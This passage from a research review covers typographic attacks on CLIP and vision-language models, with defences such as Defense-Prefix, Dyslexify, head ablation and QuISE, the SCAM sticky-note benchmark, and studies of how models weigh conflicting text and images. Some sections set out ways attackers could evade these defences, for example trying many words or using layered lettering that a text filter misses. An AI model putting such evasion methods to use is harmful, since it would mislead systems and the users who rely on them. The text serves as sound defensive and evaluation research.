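Defense-Prefix, introduced by Azuma and Matsui in 2023, doesn't change the image encoder. It learns an extra token to put before the class name in the caption. Hufe and colleagues found that, on ViT-L, it raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' sticky-note photographs from 50.6% to 82.8%, compared with 60.6% for Dyslexify. Dyslexify did better on the other two collections of attacked photographs. Since Defense-Prefix leaves the image vector unchanged, the improvement is further evidence that the vector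 still contains information about the object. For the same reason, Defense-Prefix can't protect a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked on the encoder's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector x as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

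x ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₘnₘ

Each nⱼ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and most of the strengths fⱼ are zero for any given picture. Some features respond mainly to pictures with text, and suppressing them weakens the attack, especially in the middle layers. This is consistent with the probes, where the highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12.

Dyslexify ranks heads by where they direct their attention, but a head could attend to a word and pass on only its color. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed a score that also takes account of what the head passes on. They pick a direction u and measure how much each patch's content points that way, Vⱼ = vⱼ · u. The head's total output in this direction is F = Σⱼ aⱼVⱼ. If sⱼ is the raw attention score of patch j before the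 softmax, then:

∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

This value is large when the head attends to the patch and the patch has more of the chosen content than the head's average. For pictures with text added along one edge, Liu and colleagues average the positive values over the text patches (M₁) and over the other patches (M₂), and compute M₁ / (M₁ + M₂). A head that responds equally to text patches and other patches scores about 0.5.

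The direction that represents text is unknown, so the method tries many random directions and averages their scores. The stated rationale is that a few of them, like winning lottery tickets, should happen to match a concept such as lettering. But the average includes all the directions, not just those few. For random directions, the average positive value for a patch is proportional to aⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖, its attention weight times the distance between its content and the head's output. The method can therefore work even if no single direction represents lettering.

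The search uses 1,280 unlabelled pictures and takes less than a minute per model. Hufe and colleagues' search took between one and seven hours on the full training set for the three models they timed, although they say that far fewer pictures are enough to find nearly the same heads. The table shows Liu and colleagues' accuracy measurements, averaged over five model sizes.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Sticky-note photographs | PAINT photographs | ImageNet-100 with edited-in text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
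|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Training-free method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Dyslexify was tested on only a small sample of pictures in this comparison. By the figures Hufe and colleagues published, it is 3 points behind on RTA-100, 8 on the sticky notes and 2.5 on the PAINT photographs. The PAINT difference means very little because that set has only 110 photographs.

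The group's November follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared switching off the chosen heads with switching off random ones. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the chosen set. On attacked pictures, switching off random heads lowered average accuracy in three of the five models and never raised it by more than 7.9 points. Switching off the chosen heads raised it by 13 to 23 points, which suggests that the gain depends on which heads are switched off.

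The follow-up also found that scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of heads as readable words in ViT-B/16 and a similar one in ViT-H/14, so the heads respond to letter shapes rather than to readable words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border identified the useful heads nearly as well as a border with words. Some of the "reading" heads in small models may therefore respond to the edges of a picture in general. The same concern applies to a score based on text along the bottom.

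The same paper tries to reduce the harm to ordinary pictures by switching off a head only when its output is unusually strong:

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Here φ is the strength of the head's contribution to the class token, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold. For one version of the method, this cut the average accuracy loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 point to 0.2, but lowered accuracy on the attacked collections by 0.5 to 5.6 points. It probably won't preserve the model's ability to read useful text, because a street sign can exceed the threshold just as an attack word does.

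### Attacks aimed at the defence

None of these results show how well the defences hold up against an attacker who knows about them. Security researchers normally test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues say this is not feasible here because typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable", meaning nobody can compute how a small change in a word would affect the model's output.

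That would rule out only attacks that use gradients. An attacker can still use existing techniques to try many words, fonts, sizes and positions on a dyslexic model and keep whatever works. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) measured the success rates of 579 attack texts on OpenCLIP, and Goh and colleagues found some of their best attack words by trying short class names.

Trying several words on the same picture could make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each of ten words had an independent 10% chance of misleading the model, at least one would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts on the same picture are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but accuracy measured with one random word per picture still understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

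Gradients can also help an attacker, because a word's color, contrast and position can vary continuously. Fort's experiments showed that changing the pixels around a sticker can alter CLIP's answer, even if the word stays the same. Liu and colleagues' November paper lists strongly warped or very faint text, and attacks that work through the remaining heads, as plausible ways around their defence, but they did not test these.

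### Vision-language models need more than the class token

Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many vision-language models give the patch tokens to the language model, and those still contain the word. In their July paper, Liu and colleagues adapted their method to such models by setting the chosen heads' output to zero for every patch. They tested it on RIO-Bench, the benchmark from *Read or Ignore?*. Its object questions have four options, and the attack word is one of the three wrong ones. The benchmark has 3,166 test images and three difficulty levels, based on how similar the attack word is to the right answer.

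The average gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 and 1.7 for two Gemma 3 models, and at most 0.2 for two InternVL3.5 models. Gemma 3 12B improved only from 48.2% to 49.8%, although the paper's abstract describes the gains as substantial. The November paper's claims are more cautious. On the easy and medium questions, an equal number of random heads from the same layers worked about as well as the chosen ones. On the hard questions, the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than the random heads did. This comparison used only one random set, but it gives little reason to think the method had found the source of the problem in these models.

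Disabling a fixed set of heads also can't account for the question, which determines whether the text matters. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder, so that the encoder can represent either the object or the printed word. Lu and colleagues edit the image before the model receives it, and try to remove the influence of attack words without altering all the visible text.

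Waseda and colleagues obtained much larger gains by training vision-language models on 16,000 examples from RIO-Bench. Half the examples asked about objects and half about text, and every image contained misleading words. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers also compared training only the image encoder, only the language model, and both.

| Part trained | Object questions, clean | Object questions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
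|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Image encoder | 96.9% | 62.3% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Language model | 97.9% | 98.5% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Both | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

Training the language model alone was enough, so the image encoder must already have supplied the information needed to recognize the object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, training only the image encoder did raise accuracy on attacked object questions from 73.7% to 83.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean text questions from 49.5% to 41.7%.

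The mix of training questions also matters. When Waseda and colleagues trained only on object questions, the models resisted the attacks equally well but became worse at reading. Accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3% in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

The 98.5% probably overstates how robust the trained models would be elsewhere. The same program generated the attacks for training and testing, with one font and a narrow range of sizes, and the object questions followed fixed templates.

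## The SCAM test: objects photographed beside misleading sticky notes

In RIO-Bench, a program pastes the attack words into existing pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues studied what happens when someone writes a word on a sticky note and puts it next to a real object. They released their dataset, SCAM, in April 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. The paper covers 99 contrastive models and 12 vision-language models.

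### Three versions of each scene

Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. Each photograph shows an object and a note with a handwritten English word unrelated to the object, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 of these handwritten "attack words". Some are everyday words, like "knife" and "lion", while others, like "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car.

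Each photograph also has two edited copies. In the first, the researchers painted over the writing in the note's own color, leaving the note blank. In the second, they printed the same word on the note in a standard font, matching the color of the original ink.

Comparing the handwritten version with the blank one is an intervention test. The object, the lighting and the square of paper are the same in both, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the writing. But SCAM has no version with a meaningless word, so it can't separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of having any writing there.

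*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) does include such a control. The researchers tested vision-language models that judge whether a picture is AI-generated, adding text to 100 pictures that each model had misjudged. For the model Veritas++, the most effective text supporting the right answer corrected 61% of the errors, and random text corrected 15%. For Ivy, the figures were 74% and 38%. The text's meaning clearly mattered, but random text also changed many answers. It would probably change fewer on SCAM, where most of the models are almost always right when the note is blank.

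Westerhoff and colleagues used the printed copies to test whether digital text can replace handwriting, which would save researchers a lot of work, and concluded that it can. For vision-language models, the two kinds of text produced similar overall error rates, but often on different pictures. On average, the handwritten word misled these models on 325 pictures and the printed word on 297, with 201 pictures in both groups. The match was much closer for contrastive models that were over 90% accurate when the notes were blank. The printed word misled them on 341 of the 359 pictures where the handwriting did.

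### What affects contrastive models

The 99 contrastive models lost an average of 26 points of accuracy with the handwritten words and 36 with the printed ones. The 26-point average includes 13 models that had very little training and whose accuracy changed by less than two points. Without them, the average loss is about 30 points.

Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches are generally more vulnerable. They mainly compare six models trained on LAION-2B, but these also differ in size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 make a better comparison because they have the same basic design but use patches of 32 and 16 pixels. The researchers tested versions of both trained on six datasets. ViT-B/32 was more accurate on the attacked pictures with five of the datasets, by 5.5 to 21 points, and ViT-B/16 was about 5 points more accurate with the sixth, LAION-400M. A word on a small note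 falls within only a few large patches, which probably makes it harder to read.

Finer detail doesn't always make a model more vulnerable, though. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% in the version that takes larger images. But in SigLIP, a family of contrastive models from Google, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 85.7% when the input grew from 256 to 512 pixels across and the patch size stayed the same.

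SigLIP is also trained differently from CLIP, making a separate yes-or-no decision about each image-caption pair. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared two models of each kind trained on the same dataset, SigLIP averaged 75.8% on the attacked pictures and CLIP 69.0%. SigLIP led by 12.5 points in the larger pair but by only one point in the smaller pair, so the evidence that its training method helps is weak.

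Larger notes lowered accuracy more, on average across all 99 models. The size of a contrastive model had no noticeable relation to how much accuracy it lost. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that larger printed words also lowered the accuracy of vision-language models more, although even a font size of 6 pixels lowered it by 11 points.

### Results for vision-language models

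Westerhoff and colleagues asked the vision-language models what entity the picture showed and offered two answers, the object and the attack word. The models had to reply with only the letter of the answer they chose.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llava-llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
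| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Newer models have superseded all of these. Lu and colleagues tested four others, also from 2025 or earlier, on SCAM and on two benchmarks with less arbitrary attack words. In SceneTAP, a program chooses a word and a position that suit the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes the misleading text, for example the name of something that looks like the object.

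| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini had almost no trouble with the sticky notes, but it got nearly half of the SELF questions wrong. Some of those questions may be hard even without an attack, but that can't explain most of the errors. On the balanced sample of 600 pictures from the three benchmarks, the first two models in the table averaged 88.9% without the attack words. Even if they got every SCAM and SceneTAP picture right, they must have scored at least about 67% on the SELF pictures.

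A high SCAM score therefore means that a model resists words unrelated to the object, but it gives little indication of how well the model resists more plausible words. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* found the same pattern in CLIP, where an attack was more likely to succeed if the word's vector was already close to the picture's.

### Whether the image encoder is to blame

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the smaller vision-language models are vulnerable because they use weak image encoders, and that a larger language model can compensate. All the LLaVA models they tested use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored 33.9% on SCAM by itself. LLaVA 34B scored 84.9% with the same encoder, so the encoder must supply enough information to name the object in most of the pictures.

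It is less clear that the size of the language model made the difference. LLaVA 13B did no better than LLaVA 7B. The 34B version is built on Yi, while the 13B version is built on Vicuna, so the improvement could come from Yi's training rather than its size.

Gemma 3 is a bigger problem for the explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect OpenAI's encoder here too, but Gemma 3 doesn't use it. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B, 12B and 27B models share one SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, which Google kept fixed while training them. The shared encoder cannot explain why their scores differ (58%, 52% and 82%), and the size of the language model cannot explain why the 12B model did worse than the 4B one.

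Westerhoff and colleagues tested four public SigLIP encoders of this size as zero-shot classifiers, and the encoders scored between 84% and 89% on SCAM, far above Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is not exact, because Google fine-tuned Gemma's encoder on visual assistant tasks, which may have made it more sensitive to text.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which they replaced OpenAI's encoder with one that scored 74.8% on SCAM by itself. The new model scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also scored lower on the blank notes (89.7% against 97.2%), so the words reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount (44 and 42 points). The researchers did not tune the training for the new encoder, and the new model was worse on most other benchmarks too. A more careful replacement might work better, but this one does not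 support the idea that a robust encoder makes a robust vision-language model.

Larger models don't consistently do better elsewhere. In tests by Liu and colleagues, before they applied their defence, InternVL3.5-8B scored 58.2% on attacked object questions and the 14B version scored 53.1%. On SCAM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters did much better than Llama 3.2 Vision with 90 billion, although the two results come from different studies.

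More likely, training determines how much weight the language model gives to words in a picture. This fits the finding by Waseda and colleagues that training the language model alone restored accuracy. It would also explain why models with the same encoder differ so much, though nobody has tested the explanation directly on the Gemma models.

### The effect of offering the attack word as an answer

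The question has only two options, so a model left completely unsure by the writing would guess and score about 50%. With four options, guessing would give 25%. Gemma 3 12B's score of 52.0% could mean that it was guessing, that it followed the word on about half the pictures, or some mixture of the two. llava-llama3's 39.5% is too far below 50% to be explained by guessing, so the model must often have followed the word.

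SCAM also misses some errors because it offers only two answers, the object and the attack word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* let CLIP choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that it put many attacked pictures in a class that was neither.

Naming the attack word in the question might draw a model's attention to it. Waseda and colleagues put the same attack words on pictures and asked two kinds of question, one with four options and one that asked the model to name the objects it could see. With the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 65.9%. On the open question, its score fell from 59.6 to 26.0. The two falls aren't comparable because the open question uses a different scale, which gives credit for answers close to the object's name and subtracts credit for answers close to the attack word. But the attack word wasn't in the open question, so the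 attacks don't depend on offering it as an answer.

Contrastive models' choice of the attack word is easier to excuse, because the forced-choice objection to the "iPod" result also applies to SCAM. Cheng and colleagues tested this objection on 500 ImageNet pictures with printed words. At first, CLIP could choose only between "an image of" the object and "an image of" the thing the word named. When the researchers added captions that mentioned the written word, such as one for a cat with the word "dog" on it, accuracy rose by 30 points for a smaller CLIP model and 58 for a larger one. They conclude that the problem lies in the choice of captions and that CLIP's encoder isn't flawed. That conclusion is too strong, because printed words also misled a CLIP classifier that used no captions, but some of the 26-point average loss on SCAM probably comes from the format.

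This excuse is weaker for a vision-language model, which is asked what the picture depicts. A picture of a clock beside the word "taxi" still depicts a clock, so a model that can follow the question should not answer "taxi".

### Prompts that ask the model to look more carefully

If the model has enough information about the object, a better prompt might get it to use that information. Westerhoff and colleagues tried adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but this made little difference.

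Cheng and colleagues had more success by asking for a description of the picture. They printed misleading words on 1,570 pictures and asked LLaVA-1.5 about objects, colors, counts, and everyday knowledge. With an ordinary prompt, the words lowered its accuracy by 42.3 points. Telling the model to focus on visual aspects reduced the loss to 31.6 points, and asking it to describe the picture before answering reduced it to 24.1. Asking for a detailed description and then a second look for anything it had missed reduced the loss to 18.2 points, with 74.0% accuracy on the pictures with misleading words.

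A description adds the object's name to the text the language model works from, so the printed word is no longer the only name there. The model can still describe the picture wrongly, which may be why the loss didn't disappear.

The benefit does not carry over reliably to other models. Waseda and colleagues applied Cheng and colleagues' method to six models. It raised accuracy on attacked object questions by 6 to 15 points in four of them but lowered it in the other two, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.0%. Accuracy on ordinary text questions also fell in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it dropped from 84.6% to 71.4%, probably because the model was prompted to concentrate on what things look like. The method also doubled the time per answer.

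Lu and colleagues tested a different method, artifact-aware prompting, in which the model first looks for suspicious text or logos, then answers the question with those findings available to it. On SCAM's handwritten notes, this raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by about 11 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-8B's by 6.

### QuISE: replacing the words before the model answers

Lu and colleagues' own defence, QuISE (August 2026), changes the picture instead of the prompt. It builds on their finding that words irrelevant to the question do little harm, and it works with commercial models because it needs only their answers. It has four steps:

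1. The model lists the text it can see, and a text-recognition program finds where that text is. The model then selects any text that might affect its answer.
2. The program removes the selected text. The model checks possible replacement words and keeps two that are irrelevant to both the question and the picture.
3. The program makes two edited pictures, each with a different replacement word, and the model answers the question for both.
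4. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer to the original picture.

The last step protects questions about the text. If someone asks what a shop sign says, the two edited signs have different text, so the answers should differ and the original answer is kept.

Lu and colleagues measured how many of the errors caused by an attack the defence corrected:

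recovery rate = (right without the attack, wrong with it, right with the defence) / (right without the attack, wrong with it)

They also measured a harm rate, the share of correct answers to attacked pictures that became wrong with the defence. The table covers 8,558 attacked pictures, more than half of them from SELF.

| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, artifact-aware prompt | Accuracy, QuISE | Recovery rate, prompt | Recovery rate, QuISE |
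|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 18.8% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 19.9% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 29.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 18.8% | 67.9% |

QuISE's harm rate was 0.5% to 1.1%, compared with 2.3% to 13.0% for the prompt. QuISE also turned no correct answers into wrong ones in 9,006 tests on ordinary pictures of aircraft, food and other objects.

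QuISE's main drawback, which the harm rate does not measure, is that it makes the model worse at reading text. On 1,000 questions about text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80.5% of its original score with QuISE. The two edited pictures must sometimes have led to the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model guessed from the rest of the scene. Losing a fifth of the score would be serious in a product that reads receipts or road signs. Still, the agreement rule prevents a much larger loss. With a single edited picture and no agreement check, the model kept only 40.5% of its score, and the recovery rate was just 2.6 points higher.

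Deleting the selected text gave slightly better protection than QuISE, by 0.9 to 2.5 points of accuracy, but the three open models kept 37 to 42 points less of their reading score than with QuISE. Deletion is the simpler choice for a system that never needs to read.

An attacker could also evade QuISE by using lettering that the vision-language model can read but the program misses, because QuISE keeps the original answer when the program can't locate the text. For each question, QuISE makes several extra calls to the model to find the text, check the replacement words and answer again.

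### Pictures with two layers of text

QuISE relies on the model to report the text it can see. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, found that even recent models can miss text that people read easily. They made 300 images in which two phrases of equal length occupy the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They tested two models from each of the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of phrases read without mistakes when the prompt simply asked for all the text.

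| Image size | Reader | Outlined phrase | Shaded phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | People | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Six models | 80.3–98.7% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | People | 0% | 98.7% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Six models | 0% | 93.7–100% |

A more detailed prompt stated that there were two phrases and included an instruction to ignore the outlines when reading the second. With this prompt, no model read more than 1% of the shaded phrases correctly at the larger size. The Gemini models usually returned a second phrase, but it was mostly wrong. The models could read the shading well in the small images, where the outlines had disappeared, so the sharp lettering seems to have kept them from using the softer shapes.

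These images contain no objects, so the experiment does not show how the 2026 models would perform on SCAM. It also used only one style of lettering and ten human readers. But it suggests a way around defences that check for text. A filter might read only the outlined phrase in a full-size picture and approve it, while a model that receives a reduced copy reads the shaded one. İncidelen and colleagues did not test such an attack, but a developer could guard against it by running the filter on the reduced copy the model receives.

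## Experiments in which the words and the picture disagree

When a model answers "taxi" for a clock beside a sticky note that reads "taxi", it may favor words over pictures in general, or the word may just be easier to make out than the clock. A single photograph can't separate these explanations because it contains both the word and the object. Researchers can separate them more easily if they supply the text as a separate input, since they can then give the model the text alone, the picture alone, or both.

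### False descriptions beside pictures

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that models favor text. They tested ten vision-language models on 5,500 questions from four tasks: answering questions about everyday photographs, reading scanned documents, solving mathematics problems with figures, and naming the brand a web page claims to belong to. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description for each question. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper, for example, the false description replaced the pepper with broccoli. For the web pages, the text came from the page's own code, with a made-up brand name added at the start. The researchers also warned the models that the text might be wrong.

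Each cell in this selection of the results gives accuracy with the picture alone, then accuracy with the false text added.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 87.0% → 84.6% | 56.3% → 49.3% | 90.2% → 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 85.0% → 73.6% | 58.9% → 41.2% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% → 51.6% | 69.4% → 38.2% | 52.3% → 23.9% | 88.8% → 84.8% |
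| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 90.5% → 57.5% | 55.4% → 28.9% | 89.7% → 86.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% → 49.3% | 74.0% → 38.4% | 44.9% → 32.9% | 87.4% → 41.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% → 42.9% | 64.0% → 15.1% | 34.0% → 21.7% | 66.3% → 53.5% |

The drops for brands are mostly smaller, possibly because the page's real text still followed the made-up name and partly supported the right answer.

Deng and colleagues also measured which source each model followed. They took the questions where a model gave one answer from the text alone and a different one from the picture alone, then gave it both:

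text preference = (text answers) / (text answers + picture answers)

With false descriptions of photographs, this was above 50% for seven of the ten models. It ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text", which is a fair description of LLaVA-NeXT-7B but not of Claude Sonnet. Irrelevant text had little effect. When the researchers added unrelated Wikipedia passages to the photograph questions, no model lost more than four points of accuracy.

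Several other factors changed the preference for text. In LLaVA-NeXT, it fell from 85.5% to 74.4% and then 67.6% as the language model grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters. But LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA 1.6, so size may not be the whole cause, as with that model's SCAM results. In Phi-3.5, putting the text before the picture increased the preference, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. Telling the models to focus on the image helped only a little.

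Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 examples divided equally among text-only questions, ordinary picture questions, and picture questions with true, false or irrelevant text. On photographs with false descriptions, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 82.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. With true descriptions, accuracy fell by about five points because the models made less use of helpful text too. The benefit carried over to other tasks, but only weakly to mathematics.

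### Training imbalance as an explanation

Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training on much more text than multimodal data, which here means pictures combined with text. Suppose the training set has N text-only examples and M multimodal ones. Under certain assumptions, they derive upper bounds on the model's expected loss for each kind of data. Leaving out constants and a term that both bounds share, these are:

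loss on text ≤ ε(text) + M/(N + M) · ε(cross)

loss on multimodal data ≤ ε(multimodal) + N/(N + M) · ε(cross)

Here ε(text) and ε(multimodal) are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data, and ε(cross) is the largest gap between its losses on the two kinds of data under any allowed settings. With 99 text-only examples for every multimodal one, ε(cross) has a weight of 1% in the first bound and 99% in the second. The model may therefore handle text better than pictures, which could lead it to follow the text when the two disagree.

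The last step is the weakest. These are upper bounds, so a higher bound does not mean a higher actual loss, and a model that is worse at pictures does not necessarily prefer text when it has both. The proof also assumes that the model learns from all the data at once, whereas developers usually train the language model first and add pictures later. The fine-tuning result also counts against the explanation. A thousand examples hardly change the ratio of text to pictures in a model's training data overall, yet they removed most of the damage from false descriptions of photographs. The main problem may have been too few training examples in which text and pictures disagree, rather than too few pictures.

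### Models that report the picture when asked for the caption

Deng and colleagues asked only about the picture, so the text was always the distraction. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question had five options, including the picture's label and the caption's.

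InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption, and most of their wrong answers named what was in the picture. This is the opposite of blind faith in text. Qwen2.5-VL's results depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy when asked about the picture | Accuracy when asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 86.6% |
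| Bird colors | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 98.4% |

The pictures in the two CIFAR datasets are 32 pixels across. Their low resolution may plausibly explain why the model followed the caption on those datasets but not on Pascal VOC, though Hua and colleagues did not vary the resolution to test this.

The models had taken in both sources, since linear probes could recover the picture's label and the caption's, and could also detect whether the two agreed. In Qwen2.5-VL, multiplying the output of one attention head by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 34.5% to 47.5%, but lowered accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. Part of the preference for one source over the other therefore arises after the model has read the caption and recognized the object.

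*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found evidence that the clarity of the picture and the model's handling of text both affect whether it repeats a false number from the prompt. The researchers chose pictures of objects that three models could count correctly, then gave the models prompts that overstated the number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more, they repeated the false number increasingly often, in up to 80–90% of responses. Their confidence in the true count also fell once there were more than four objects, but for individual pictures, confidence correlated only modestly with repeating the false number.

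Disabling three to ten attention heads per model cut the share of responses with the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%. Accuracy on direct counting questions stayed about the same or improved, so disabling the heads mainly affected how much the models used the number in the request. Two of the models have the same language model but different image encoders, and they shared five of their ten most influential heads. This suggests that much of the tendency to use the number in the request comes from the language model.

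### A formula for combining text and picture

If the clarity of the text and the picture affects which one a model follows, researchers need to measure it separately for each. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) did this by measuring how uncertain a model was when given only one of them. The more uncertain a model was about the text relative to the picture, the less often it followed the text. The relative uncertainty at which a model followed each source half the time differed between models, and the paper uses it as a measure of each model's built-in preference.

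Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this idea into a formula that predicts individual choices. They used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. Many of the passages came from Deng and colleagues. Barua and colleagues weakened the picture with six levels of blur and the passage by replacing anywhere from none to all of its words at random, which gave 36 combinations per question.

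They express a model's preference in log-odds:

s = ln [ P(text's answer) / P(picture's answer) ]

At s = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and a positive s favors the text. The researchers measured s four times: with the question alone (π₀), with the text added (s_T), with the picture added (s_V), and with both (s_J). The evidence from each source is the change it makes by itself:

e_T = s_T − π₀ and e_V = s_V − π₀

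In Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log-odds add up. An unbiased observer would therefore have s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀. Barua and colleagues allow for bias with two parameters, a weight for text and a weight for pictures:

s_J = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

They fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, using only cases where at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the choices for new questions where both were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in s_J that each rule explained, averaged over the three datasets.

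| Model | Follow only the more confident source | Add the evidence without weights | Add the evidence with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The first rule's poor results suggest that the models blend the two sources instead of choosing one. The weights were also stable when the researchers replaced the blur with blacked-out pixels and the random words with fluent but increasingly vague passages. The old weights predicted the new choices almost as well as refitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

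The formula predicts the log-odds a model assigns between two given answers better than it predicts the model's final answer. When the models reasoned before picking an option, their choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of cases, even after the researchers excluded choices that changed with the order of the options. The formula also doesn't explain why a model has its particular weights, and the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters.

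### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a blue sky, the passage describes it as gray, and the question is what color the sky is. All the numbers here are illustrative. The question alone slightly favors blue, so π₀ = −0.5. The passage is explicit (e_T = 5), while the photograph is less decisive (e_V = −2). The model gives text a weight of 0.5 and pictures a weight of 0.8:

s_J = 0.5 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) − 0.5 = 0.4

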